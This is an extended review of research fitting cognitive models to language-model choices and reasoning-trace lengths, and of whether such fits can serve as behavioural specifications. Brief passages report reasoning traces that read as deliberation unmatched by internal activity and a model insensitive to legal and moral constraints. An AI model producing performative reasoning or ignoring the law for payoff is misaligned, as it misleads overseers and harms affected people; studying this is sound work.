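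Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more informative than their effort comparison. They checked whether the models wrote more for subtraction than for addition, for sums with carrying than for sums without it, for three numbers than for two, and for two digits than for one. The models did so in 47 of 48 comparisons. These are 16 comparisons repeated at three similar settings, but the results are still hard to explain if the models pad every answer equally. People found carrying significantly harder when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same difference.

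Developers often make a small reasoning model by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's written reasoning. This seems to weaken the correspondence. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with six models distilled from it and with those six models before distillation.

| Models | Average correlation with human response times | Average accuracy |
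|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six models before distillation | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| The same six after distillation | 0.34 | 90.0% |

A fixed multiplier can't explain the drop in correlation, although Hu, Peng and colleagues propose one. They claim the distilled models inflate their original answers by a factor of about 2.44, whatever the difficulty. But they calculated the correlations on logarithms, and multiplying every trace's length by 2.44 adds the same constant to every logarithm, which leaves a correlation unchanged. The distilled models must have changed how they divide tokens among individual problems. The multiplier came from average length divided by accuracy, so it could not show this change.

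They also conclude that human-like effort emerges from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own reasoning and gets a reward for correct answers. The table gives only modest support for this. DeepSeek-V3 and the six original models had not gone through R1's reasoning training, yet they came fairly close to R1 when prompted to think step by step. Much of the correspondence may come from writing out the steps. Distillation raised accuracy but lowered the correlation, so a model evidently doesn't need to become more human-like in effort to be right more often.

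### Problems without a procedure

If trace length only reflects the number of steps in a known procedure, the correspondence should disappear when there is no procedure to follow. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested this with 160 short stories. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The reader decides whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. The form of the question doesn't show how hard it is.

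The 120 participants took longer over longer stories, so Arthur removed the effect of length. Across seven reasoning models, the remaining correlations with human response times ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. The correlation was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, but this difference could be due to chance. Because people's response times are noisy, no predictor could explain all of their variation. Of the variation that could be explained, gpt-oss-120b accounted for about 35%.

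Part of the mismatch is noise from the models. Arthur first ran each model once at temperature 0. When gpt-oss-20b instead answered each question 25 times at temperature 1, its average trace length correlated at 0.55 with people's response times, up from 0.41. A single trace, like a single participant's response time, is a poor measure of how much effort a problem takes.

Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, used a task with no correct answer. In it, 1,854 people compared pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models, including o3, Grok 4 and Gemma 4 26B, judged the same pairs. Davidson set the difficulty in advance by varying how much the two posts differed in offensiveness, so the study gives better evidence than a correlation across problems that merely happened to differ in difficulty.

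When both posts contained the same slur, people took about 31% longer than on other pairs. The models' traces were also longer, by between 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B). Because the increase varied so much across models, a researcher would have to calibrate each model separately to convert tokens into seconds.

Trace length can identify the kinds of posts that people find difficult, but it is a poor predictor of how long one moderator will take over one post. The correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19 for a single decision by one person, but 0.85 to 0.93 for averages over the 28 combinations of slurs. When Davidson grouped the pairs at random, the correlations stayed as low as for single decisions, so averaging alone did not create the high figures.

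The models also disagreed with participants more often on pairs that drew longer reasoning traces. They made the same choice as the participant on 75% to 95% of the pairs with the shortest traces and on 51% to 63% of those with the longest.

A resource-rational agent would not necessarily think longer when two posts are about equally offensive, because choosing the wrong one would do little harm. Extra thought is worthwhile only if some other detail could make one post clearly worse. Summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggest that it was considering such details, since topics, replies and numbers of likes appeared in them more often when the slurs were the same. To tell whether the extra thought was worthwhile, a researcher would have to estimate how often those details change the verdict and how much harm a wrong verdict does.

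People's response times and the number of reasoning tokens models used largely failed to correspond on a task that relies on intuition about language. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used invented Italian words. In one experiment, 60 people saw a real word, such as *alcolismo*, and decided which of two invented words, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. In the other, the first word was invented and the words to choose from were real. The researchers compared response times with the reasoning tokens of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, using two prompts in each experiment.

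Only one of the eight correlations was reliable, at 0.28 for o4-mini. Chance would produce at least one such result in about a third of studies with eight independent tests. With 50 items per experiment, Chen and colleagues could easily have missed a weak correlation, but not one as strong as those on arithmetic or logic. The models' choices also matched people's only slightly better than chance, if at all. If a model isn't solving the same problem as people, there is little reason to expect its effort to match theirs.

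### Computation that leaves no tokens

All of these comparisons assume that more tokens mean more thinking, but Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* shows one way this can fail. The researchers used the internal activity of two open models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, to estimate which answer each model favoured while it was still writing. The text often read like deliberation that the internal activity did not match, especially early in the reasoning on easier tasks. Stopping the model once the internal activity indicated an answer with enough confidence could save the unnecessary tokens. On easy problems, then, the models used more tokens than a resource-rational agent would.

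A model can also solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, as gpt-oss-120b largely did on the five tasks where removing its reasoning trace barely changed its accuracy. The computation then happens in the network's layers, which always run in full. If a model answers both easy and hard problems without a trace, its token count is the same for both, so it cannot correlate with how long people take.

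Such a model could still be resource-rational. Suppose its accuracy without reasoning rises from 50% to 90%, and the curve becomes 1 − 0.1 × e^(−n/1000). The first token then adds only 0.0001 to its accuracy, which equals the cost per token in the earlier example, so the best length falls from 1,609 tokens to zero. The theory thus predicts shorter traces for a more capable model. A cost fitted to an older model's traces would therefore do little to predict its successor's traces unless the researcher measured the accuracy curve again, starting with the accuracy at zero tokens.

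Given that curve, the missing experiment is fairly simple. The researcher tells the model what a correct answer earns and what each token costs, and varies both. In the original example, doubling the cost should shorten the average trace from 1,609 tokens to 916, and doubling the reward as well should bring it back to 1,609. A model that follows habits from its training would write about the same amount each time. The experiment works only on problems that the model can't solve in its layers alone, without writing out its reasoning.

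## How does training change which models fit?

Two language models from the same family can choose very differently after different training. In Ge and colleagues' pairs of related models, the versions trained for mathematical reasoning chose much more like expected-value maximisers when given stated odds. Distillation weakened the match between the length of reasoning traces and human response times. A cognitive model that fits one language model may therefore not fit its successor, depending on why it fits the first.

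### Three reasons for a fit

One possible reason is imitation. Much of the human text a base model learns from describes choices or argues for them. If people who write about gambles dislike losses, a model that continues their text accurately will seem to dislike losses too.

The fit may instead come from the task. Some tasks have one good solution, and any capable agent will approach it regardless of what it learned from. If people also come close to that solution, one equation can describe both people and language models.

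The developer may also have rewarded a particular style of choice during post-training. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer cautious financial advice, the model may look risk-averse even if neither human text nor the task would have made it so.

These explanations predict different things:

| Reason for the fit | As models grow | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Choices move closer to people's | The fit weakens if the new rewards have nothing to do with how people choose |
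| One good solution | Choices approach that solution, and distortions such as loss aversion fade | Any training that makes the model more capable has the same effect |
| A rewarded style | Size alone has no predictable effect | The fit improves or worsens, depending on what the developer rewards |

We can tell which explanation is right by comparing versions of a model, but not from a single fit. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) evaluates a wide range of models on Psych-201, a large dataset of transcripts from behavioural experiments. Base models predicted people's responses better with each generation, as the imitation explanation implies. Every kind of post-training made the predictions worse, and the gap between base and post-trained models was wider in newer models.

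The direction of the change can also depend on the developer. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made Llama and Qwen more likely to put personal preferences before cultural norms, and DeepSeek and Mistral less likely to. Differences in what the training rewarded are a more likely cause than greater capability, which would not obviously push models in opposite directions.

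Some human-like errors count against the idea that every capable agent approaches the same solution. For any two events, the probability of A plus that of B should equal the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A or B". Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4's estimates systematically broke this rule, much as people's do. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and more capable models may make fewer errors of this kind.

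### Starting from the system's own task

A researcher can also set human models aside and ask what problem the language model was built to solve. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compare this approach with reasoning in biology. Clark's nutcrackers live on thousands of seeds that they bury and have to find again, so we would expect them to have good spatial memory, and they do. For a language model, the corresponding facts are its training task (predicting the next word), the text it trained on, and what its network can compute.

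McCoy and colleagues predicted from these facts that a language model would answer more accurately when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even if the task doesn't depend on how common it is. They asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29. The number 30 appears in text much more often than 29.

A model of human counting would not predict this. People lose their place in long lists, so they should do about equally well with 29 letters and 30. Bayes' rule shows how the gap could arise:

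P(answer given the list) ∝ P(answer) × P(list given the answer)

Suppose 30 is ten times as common as 29, and GPT-4's reading of the list favours the correct count by 4 to 1. If the list has 30 letters, both factors favour 30, by a combined 40 to 1, so the model is right 98% of the time. If it has 29, the factors favour different numbers, and the combined odds still favour 30 by 2.5 to 1, so the model is right only 29% of the time. These inputs are invented, but they show how a tenfold difference in how common two numbers are can greatly change accuracy.

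The same calculation predicts that if the model's reading of the list improved until it favoured the correct count by 1,000 to 1, the model would be right 99% of the time with 29 letters. Models that write out a count before answering should therefore show much less of this effect.

McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning for later work. They conjectured that text prediction shapes a model more, because that phase of training lasts much longer. But a short phase of post-training evidently has a large effect on a model's choices, so an analysis like theirs has to include what post-training rewarded.

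### Forecasting 10,050 human decisions

The most direct comparison of models before and after post-training comes from Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They took 120 pairs of open-weight models, each a base model and a post-trained (in their term, "aligned") version from the same organisation, and tested which model in each pair better predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games.

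In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides 20 times whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, whatever the product's quality. The third game is a price negotiation. The others are ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. In both, each player has two options, and the payoffs depend on both players' choices.

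The researchers gave each language model the rules and the history up to a decision. They read off the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject", without letting the model write anything. In each comparison, they counted the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's decisions as the better one. Shapira and colleagues also ran the test on games played only once and on 1,001 choices between lotteries.

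| Decisions | Wins for base models | Wins for post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Two-option games, ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Two-option games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The prompt format doesn't explain the advantage of base models in the longer games. They still won about five times as often whether both models in a pair received the same plain text or the post-trained model's chat format. Telling the models to answer as a selfish or emotional person also made little difference.

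Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training makes a model better at predicting what people approve of and worse at predicting what they do. A common form of post-training rewards good answers but penalises moving too far from the base model. Its ideal result is:

new probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward / k)

Here k sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 60% to cooperation and 40% to retaliation, and raters prefer cooperation, so its reward is 2 points higher. With k at 1, training raises the odds of cooperation from 1.5 to about 11, which is a probability of 92%. If people retaliate 40% of the time, the post-trained model will predict them badly because it gives retaliation only 8%.

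In games played once, this shift can help. People's choices correlated at 0.62 with the equilibrium, the solution from game theory in which neither player gains by switching strategy. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. The explanation is less secure for lotteries, because Shapira and colleagues report no similar measurement of how close people or models came to the rational benchmark.

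They also found that post-trained models won more comparisons than base models in the first round of the longer games, before there was any history to react to. The lead was clear only in bargaining (61 to 32). The margins in negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23) could easily be due to chance. From the second round on, base models won by large margins in all three games.

These results fit the reward-based explanation well. If post-training had simply damaged the models, they would have done worse on every kind of decision. The base models' advantage also grew with size, as you'd expect if larger base models imitate people better. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for the smallest models to 0.36 for the largest.

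The lottery result seems to conflict with the Psych-201 finding that all post-training reduces the match with people. This may be because transcripts of experiments often include a participant's earlier choices, as they do in the longer games, whereas each lottery stood alone. Neither result shows how current frontier models compare with their base versions, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release those versions. Shapira and colleagues also didn't let the models reason in writing.

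### Predicting people and choosing like them

Predicting a person's choice is a different task from making a choice. A language model could maximise expected value in its own choices while correctly forecasting that people won't. Shapira and colleagues tested forecasts of people's choices. A behavioural specification for an AI agent requires data on the agent's own choices, so a language model's success at predicting people is weak evidence of whether human parameters describe it.

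Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, gave language models released in 2024 the two tasks separately. In one task the models predicted what a participant would choose, and in the other they made the choice themselves. The study used 9,831 problems from choices13k, a large dataset of human choices between gambles. The table gives correlations for the predictions.

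| Predictions | With the expected-value choice | With people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no written reasoning | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, written reasoning | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, no written reasoning | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, written reasoning | 0.94 | 0.61 |

With written reasoning, both models predicted that people would choose far more rationally than they did. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with the expected-value choice. For GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning slightly raised the correlation between its predictions and people's choices, but it also raised the mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.160 because the predictions became too extreme. Always predicting the option with the higher average would have given a correlation of only 0.48, so the models' departures from that rule carried some information about people.

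When GPT-4o made the choices itself with written reasoning, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value. It predicted people's choices in much the same way as it made its own. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people chose.

People make a similar mistake about each other, as they also tend to assume that others choose rationally. In a second experiment, the models saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants. This refines the imitation explanation, because a language model learns more from what people write about choices than from the choices themselves. Liu and colleagues add that editors remove many mistakes from the books and articles in the training data.

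### Training on people's choices

If training on text alone doesn't make a language model choose like a person, researchers can train it on records of human choices. Binz and Schulz (2024), in *Turning Large Language Models into Cognitive Models*, did this without changing the network. They gave descriptions of gambles to LLaMA-65B, a base model, recorded the activity in its last layer, and fitted a simple equation that predicts human choices from that activity.

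LLaMA's own answers predicted people's choices little better than guessing. With the fitted equation, the predictions were slightly better than those of BEAST, a specialised model of choices between gambles, and clearly better than those of a specialised learning model in a task with two slot machines. The network's activity therefore contained information about human choices that was missing from its answers. Some of that information came from encoding the question, because the same method also beat guessing when applied to a network with random weights.

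The successor, Centaur, covers far more of psychology. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by adding trainable parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, equal to 0.15% of the original number (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They trained these on Psych-101, which holds more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They trained the model to predict only the words that recorded a person's response, not the experiments' instructions.

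For participants left out of the training, Centaur typically gave the choice they made a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for cognitive models designed for each experiment. It beat those cognitive models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data. One replaced the usual story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another added a third slot machine to the usual two.

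These comparisons put the cognitive models at some disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers normally fit such models to each person, but here the models were tested on people whose data had not been used to fit them.

Their main objection is about how Centaur behaves when it has to act alone. For each prediction in the main test, Centaur is given everything the participant has done so far. If someone repeats their last choice on 90% of trials, a rule that always predicts a repeat will be right 90% of the time, but a simulated participant following that rule would never learn anything.

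Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make its own choices in a task with two machines, which paid out 80% and 20% of the time until the odds swapped after trial 50. People usually switch a few trials after such a change, but Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. Llama 3.1 70B switched more convincingly, even though Centaur had better predicted the individual choices of a simulated learner in the same task. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people, both by keeping old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

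Binz and colleagues had run a similar check with a more favourable result. In the horizon task, where people explore more when they have more choices left, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. But Namazova and colleagues found that, in the same task, Centaur did not respond to the number of remaining choices as people do.

Critics also question whether Centaur uses the instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models, though less well than with the original instructions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* had already raised the same suspicion. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies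 on statistical patterns in the responses.

However, the instruction to output J is a weaker test than it looks. The rest of the prompt showed a participant who did not always press J, so a good forecaster should have ignored the instruction. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) points out that Centaur has the same task in all 160 experiments, which is to continue a story about a participant, and is never a participant itself.

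According to O'Grady (2025), critics noted that other tests showed Centaur could recall more digits and respond faster than any person can. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* also reports that Centaur's short-term memory differed considerably from people's. In Guiomar and colleagues' four-button task, the Centaur models performed near chance.

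*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing a mechanism. That objection rules out transfer of process but not practical use of Centaur. Binz and colleagues, for example, used Centaur to improve a simple rule for how people chose between products rated by four experts. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, then adjusted the rule. The new rule, a weighted average of two shortcuts, fitted as well as Centaur and remained readable. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a later system, GeCCo, in which a language model writes cognitive models as computer code. Without any training on human choices, GeCCo produced models that matched or exceeded Centaur.

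In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained and tested Chiron, the newest model of this kind, on data from 36 areas of behaviour and 78 social science experiments. When simulating experiments, Chiron estimated the size of effects on people with 82% to 94% less error. That result is about groups of people, so a model could achieve it without simulating any one person well.

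### Changing one attitude to risk

A developer may want to change only how a model treats risk. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct to match the risk attitudes of invented characters. For each character, the training made the model more likely to produce a statement that fit the character, such as one about the thrill of betting, and less likely to produce one that didn't. The researchers then had the models choose between gambles and sure amounts on behalf of new characters, and fitted prospect theory to the choices.

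| Character | Intended change in λ | Llama, before → after | OLMo, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks risk with gains and losses | Down | 0.42 → 0.16 | 1.03 → 0.98 |
| Seeks risk with gains only | Up | 0.53 → 0.74 | 1.05 → 1.07 |
| Seeks risk with losses only | Down | 0.31 → 0.13 | 1.03 → 1.01 |
| Avoids risk with both | Up | 0.32 → 0.55 | 1.03 → 1.09 |

Training on statements about risk, with no gambles, moved loss aversion (λ) in the intended direction every time. Before training, Llama's most cautious character had a lower λ than its boldest one. But the changes in OLMo were tiny, and the curvature for gains changed by less than 0.01 in both models.

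The fitted values also remained far from human ones. With the parameters fitted to the trained Llama's most cautious character, prospect theory predicts that the character would accept a coin toss that wins $60 or loses $100, a bet few people would call cautious.

The training labels were also questionable. The researchers had a language model infer each character's attitude to risk from its description, and in their first test Llama had classed 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. Training on such labels can teach a model a gender stereotype about risk instead of people's actual preferences.

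Steering changes a model's choices without retraining it, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it runs. To find such a pattern for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying odds. The gamble Gemma chose stayed for the next choice, paired with a new one, so the gambles it preferred appeared more often. These frequencies measured Gemma's preferences without assuming any theory of choice.

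Expected utility predicts that the trade-off between $50 and $100 is the same everywhere on that map. If $0 is worth 0, $100 is worth 1 and $50 is worth u, a gamble's value is P($100) + u × P($50), so an extra 10 points of probability on $50 are always worth the same as an extra 10u points on $100. Prospect theory lets this trade-off vary, but in a regular way. Judged by eye, Gemma's preferences resembled neither pattern, and no value of u would make them resemble the one expected utility predicts.

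The researchers then looked for internal activity that correlated with Gemma's preferences and used it as the steering pattern. Adding the pattern made Gemma more likely to take the risky option in four classic gambles, and subtracting it made Gemma more cautious. Steering also changed how risky Gemma rated 150 everyday activities, such as bungee jumping. A pattern derived from lists of words about risk and safety had little effect on the gambles.

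A developer can therefore steer Gemma towards caution without an equation that describes its choices, but needs one to predict which bets the steered model will refuse.

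## Can a fitted cognitive model serve as a behavioural specification?

A fitted cognitive model can specify what a language model will do, as long as somebody has checked its predictions on the kind of decision that matters. It can't determine what the language model should do, and it doesn't describe the person the language model acts for. These three uses are easy to confuse because the same equation can express all of them. A loss aversion (λ) of 1.05 could be a forecast of which bets a trading agent will accept, a target that its developer chose, or an estimate of how much its customer minds losing money.

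### Three uses of the same equation

Suppose an agent's choices give a loss-aversion parameter λ of 1.05 and its customer's choices give 2.25, with no other distortions. A model fitted to the agent's choices may predict very accurately that the agent will accept a coin toss that wins £100 or loses £60. But the customer would refuse that bet, and the developer may never have decided whether the agent should accept it. Another 10,000 choices from the agent would make the forecast more precise but add no information about the customer's wishes or the developer's intentions.

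Safety researchers distinguish what a system should do from whether it does it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate headings for specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does. A fitted model can help with verification, but somebody still has to choose the rule. For example, if the rule is to refuse any 50–50 bet unless the gain is at least twice the loss, a λ of 1.05 shows, before the agent makes any trades, that it will break the rule.

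A cognitive model can also closely fit behaviour that nobody should want. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 was surprisingly insensitive to the legal constraints and moral rules in their scenarios. That insensitivity makes its choices easier to predict, but few employers would want an agent that ignores the law when the average payoff is high enough.

Copying people's parameters into the agent wouldn't solve this problem. A customer may want an agent to respect their dislike of losses but not overvalue long shots as people do. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, add that human values are latent and depend on context, and that well-known biases distort the human feedback developers use in training. An equation fitted to people's choices would include those biases along with their values.

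Whether an agent needs a description of its user depends on its role. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish two roles. A proxy should copy its user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool comes with an attitude that the developer has set or tightly limited, and the user picks from a menu. They lean towards the tool, partly because some users would choose reckless agents and partly because a person's attitude to risk is hard to measure well enough to copy.

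People's lottery choices are a poor guide to how much risk an agent should take for them. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which people were more cautious with real payoffs than with hypothetical ones. Raising the stakes made people even more cautious, but only when the payoffs were real. An app that fitted prospect theory to a new customer's answers about imaginary bets would therefore tend to make its agent take too much risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend asking customers to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then assigning each customer to a broad risk class. Such ratings were fairly reliable in a survey of about 22,000 Germans.

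A language model's choices are no substitute for the user's. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) fitted a learning model to Llama-3.3-70B and to people in a foraging task with predators. The average risk preference was similar, at 0.65 for the language model and 0.74 for people, but the standard deviation was 0.19 across copies of the language model and 0.33 across people. The copies could approximate an average person while missing many of the unusually cautious or bold people, who most need their agents adjusted.

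### What a predictive specification has to state

To be useful as a forecast, a specification needs:

- a scope, meaning the kinds of decision, prompt formats, settings and model version that it covers;
- error bounds for each kind of decision, including the direction of the errors;
- evidence that its predictions hold across formats and versions;
- a test that shows when the system has departed from it.

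A fitted cognitive model can predict one kind of choice very accurately without predicting other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, to choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. For each model and subject, a single ranking fitted to the model's choices predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 89%. The paper then used these rankings in behavioural experiments and, as its title indicates, the stated preferences failed to work as incentives. A specification based on the rankings would predict a model's answers to further questions of the same type, but not how hard it works to bring about an outcome it ranks highly.

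*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games. It fitted a model to the preferences that language models expressed when asked directly, then used the same parameters to predict the last round of each game. It used the last round because there is nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a wrong prediction. The predicted and observed outcomes still differed, most consistently in how much money the language model made for itself.

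Format and wording matter too. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish stability, giving the same answers after changes that shouldn't matter, from consistency across larger changes such as a new subject. To measure stability, they offered a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a made-up currency) against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They then estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which a chooser is indifferent between the two. The table shows how much this estimate varied, in tokens. The first column is the standard deviation when the prompt stayed the same, and the others show the largest difference between versions of the task.

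| Model | Same prompt repeated | Reworded prompt* | Order of options | One list or separate prompts | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Leaving out the fifth of the variants that varied most.

One measurement would be enough to predict how three of these models choose between these gambles in any of the tested formats, but a specification for Claude Opus 5 would have to give a range or specify the format.

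A specification can become out of date when the model is updated. The certainty equivalent of the full-size GPT models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. An expected-value maximiser that takes the sure amount in a tie would switch between 9 and 10 tokens, so GPT-5.6 matches that rule almost exactly. Offered a sure 8 tokens, GPT-4.1 would usually take them, while GPT-5.6 would usually gamble. A company that upgraded its agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 but kept the old specification would mispredict this choice nearly every time.

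The version can also change without a new name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists less visible causes of change, including new system prompts, different graphics processors and routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers.

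### Detecting a departure

A simple way to test for such changes is to ask the old and new versions the same questions and count the differences. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines drift as the probability that two consecutive versions produce different outcomes, such as answering or declining, for the same request. The differences show which requests somebody should inspect, though some may arise because the update corrected a mistake.

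The alarm threshold has to allow for a model answering the same question differently when asked again. When researchers repeated questions to the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, 2.8% of GPT-3.5's answers and 7.0% of GPT-4's differed. Suppose a trading agent's answers differ 3% of the time and its owner keeps 200 test gambles. About six answers will differ even if the agent hasn't changed. An alarm set at 12 or more differences would go off by chance about once in 50 tests. If an update raised the share of differing answers to 10%, the alarm would catch it about 98% of the time, but if the share rose only to 5%, it would catch it about 30% of the time. More test gambles would make the smaller change easier to detect.

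More sensitive tests exist for systems that provide their token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that these probabilities can reveal a change as small as a single step of further training. Most users don't need to detect every such change, but they do need to know whether the agent will still refuse the bets it used to refuse, and for that they have to test its choices.

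Unlike a count of differences, a fitted cognitive model has parameters that may show the direction of a change, such as a fall in λ from 1.5 to 1.0. It also predicts choices outside the test set, so the owner can compare the agent's real trades with the forecast. If the model predicted that the agent would accept 60% of last week's offers and the agent accepted 80%, something is wrong with either the agent or the model.

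### What an error of 0.13 can mean for 1,000 decisions

Average error can make a forecast look safer than it is. When Wang and colleagues fitted prospect theory to Gemini-2.5-Flash, the mean absolute error was 0.134, well below their threshold of 0.20 for a usable fit.

With an error of this size, the equation might predict that an agent will accept a certain kind of bet 60% of the time when the true rate is 73%. Over 1,000 such decisions, the owner would expect 600 accepted bets and get 730. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 30, so the equation's error accounts for nearly all of the extra 130. If each bet is a coin toss that can lose £60, about 65 of the extra bets will lose £60 each.

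The total would be much closer if the errors went in different directions. If the equation is 13 points too low on 500 decisions and 13 points too high on another 500, the two errors of 65 bets cancel. That might satisfy someone who only needs the total number of bets, but not a customer who cares which bets the agent takes. Errors are most likely to go in the same direction when the decisions are similar, because the equation receives similar inputs and misses the same thing each time.

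The average also doesn't show how the errors are spread. An equation could be right on half of the test questions and wrong by 26 points on the other half. If the agent's work resembles only the second half, the forecast for 1,000 decisions will be off by 260. A usable error bound therefore has to come from decisions like those the agent will face, and it should include the direction of the errors.

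### What a user may rely on in four cases

In the most promising case for prospect theory, the equation keeps its form but needs new parameters. Among the models that Marks and Vollberg tested, Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.3 are the best candidates. A user could forecast which even bets Kimi K2.5 will accept from its own fitted values instead of the 1992 human ones. The forecast may not hold for long odds or for risks described in words, which the fit didn't cover. Accuracy also varies between models. For the eight models that prospect theory fitted best, it correctly predicted between 73% and 95% of the choices. A user would still need a held-out test before depending on any of these fits.

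For other language models, the fitted cognitive model reduces to expected value. GPT-5.6 is the clearest current example. A user can predict such a model's choices without the cognitive model by calculating each option's expected value and using a separate rule for ties. These predictions still hold when the problem is reworded.

But an agent needs probabilities to apply the expected-value rule. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to pay for an expensive refundable fare in case a meeting moves, and nobody has told it how likely that is. If it estimates 10% and the user would have said 40%, they can choose differently even though both maximise expected value. To predict the agent's choice, the user has to know its estimate as well as its rule. An almost perfect fit to gambles with stated odds provides no information about such estimates.

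Sometimes the equation is wrong in a regular way, and a researcher can model the error, for example by adding a constant for position bias. This might work for Claude Opus 5, whose certainty equivalent moved by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether the choices came in one list or in separate prompts. If the certainty equivalent were 7.5 tokens in one format and 9 in the other, the model would take a sure 8 tokens in the first and gamble in the second. A user could rely on a correction for format if the same shift appeared with other gambles. Until somebody tests this, it is safer to forecast a range that covers both formats and make no prediction for sure amounts inside it.

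In the last case there are no stable parameters. GPT-4.1's fitted choice sensitivity (β) went from one extreme to the other depending on whether the model was given stated odds or past payoffs, and two of the models Wang and colleagues tested had no usable fit. Passing the thresholds doesn't rule this problem out. GPT-5-Mini passed both, with an error of 0.115, but its λ was 4, the highest value the search allowed.

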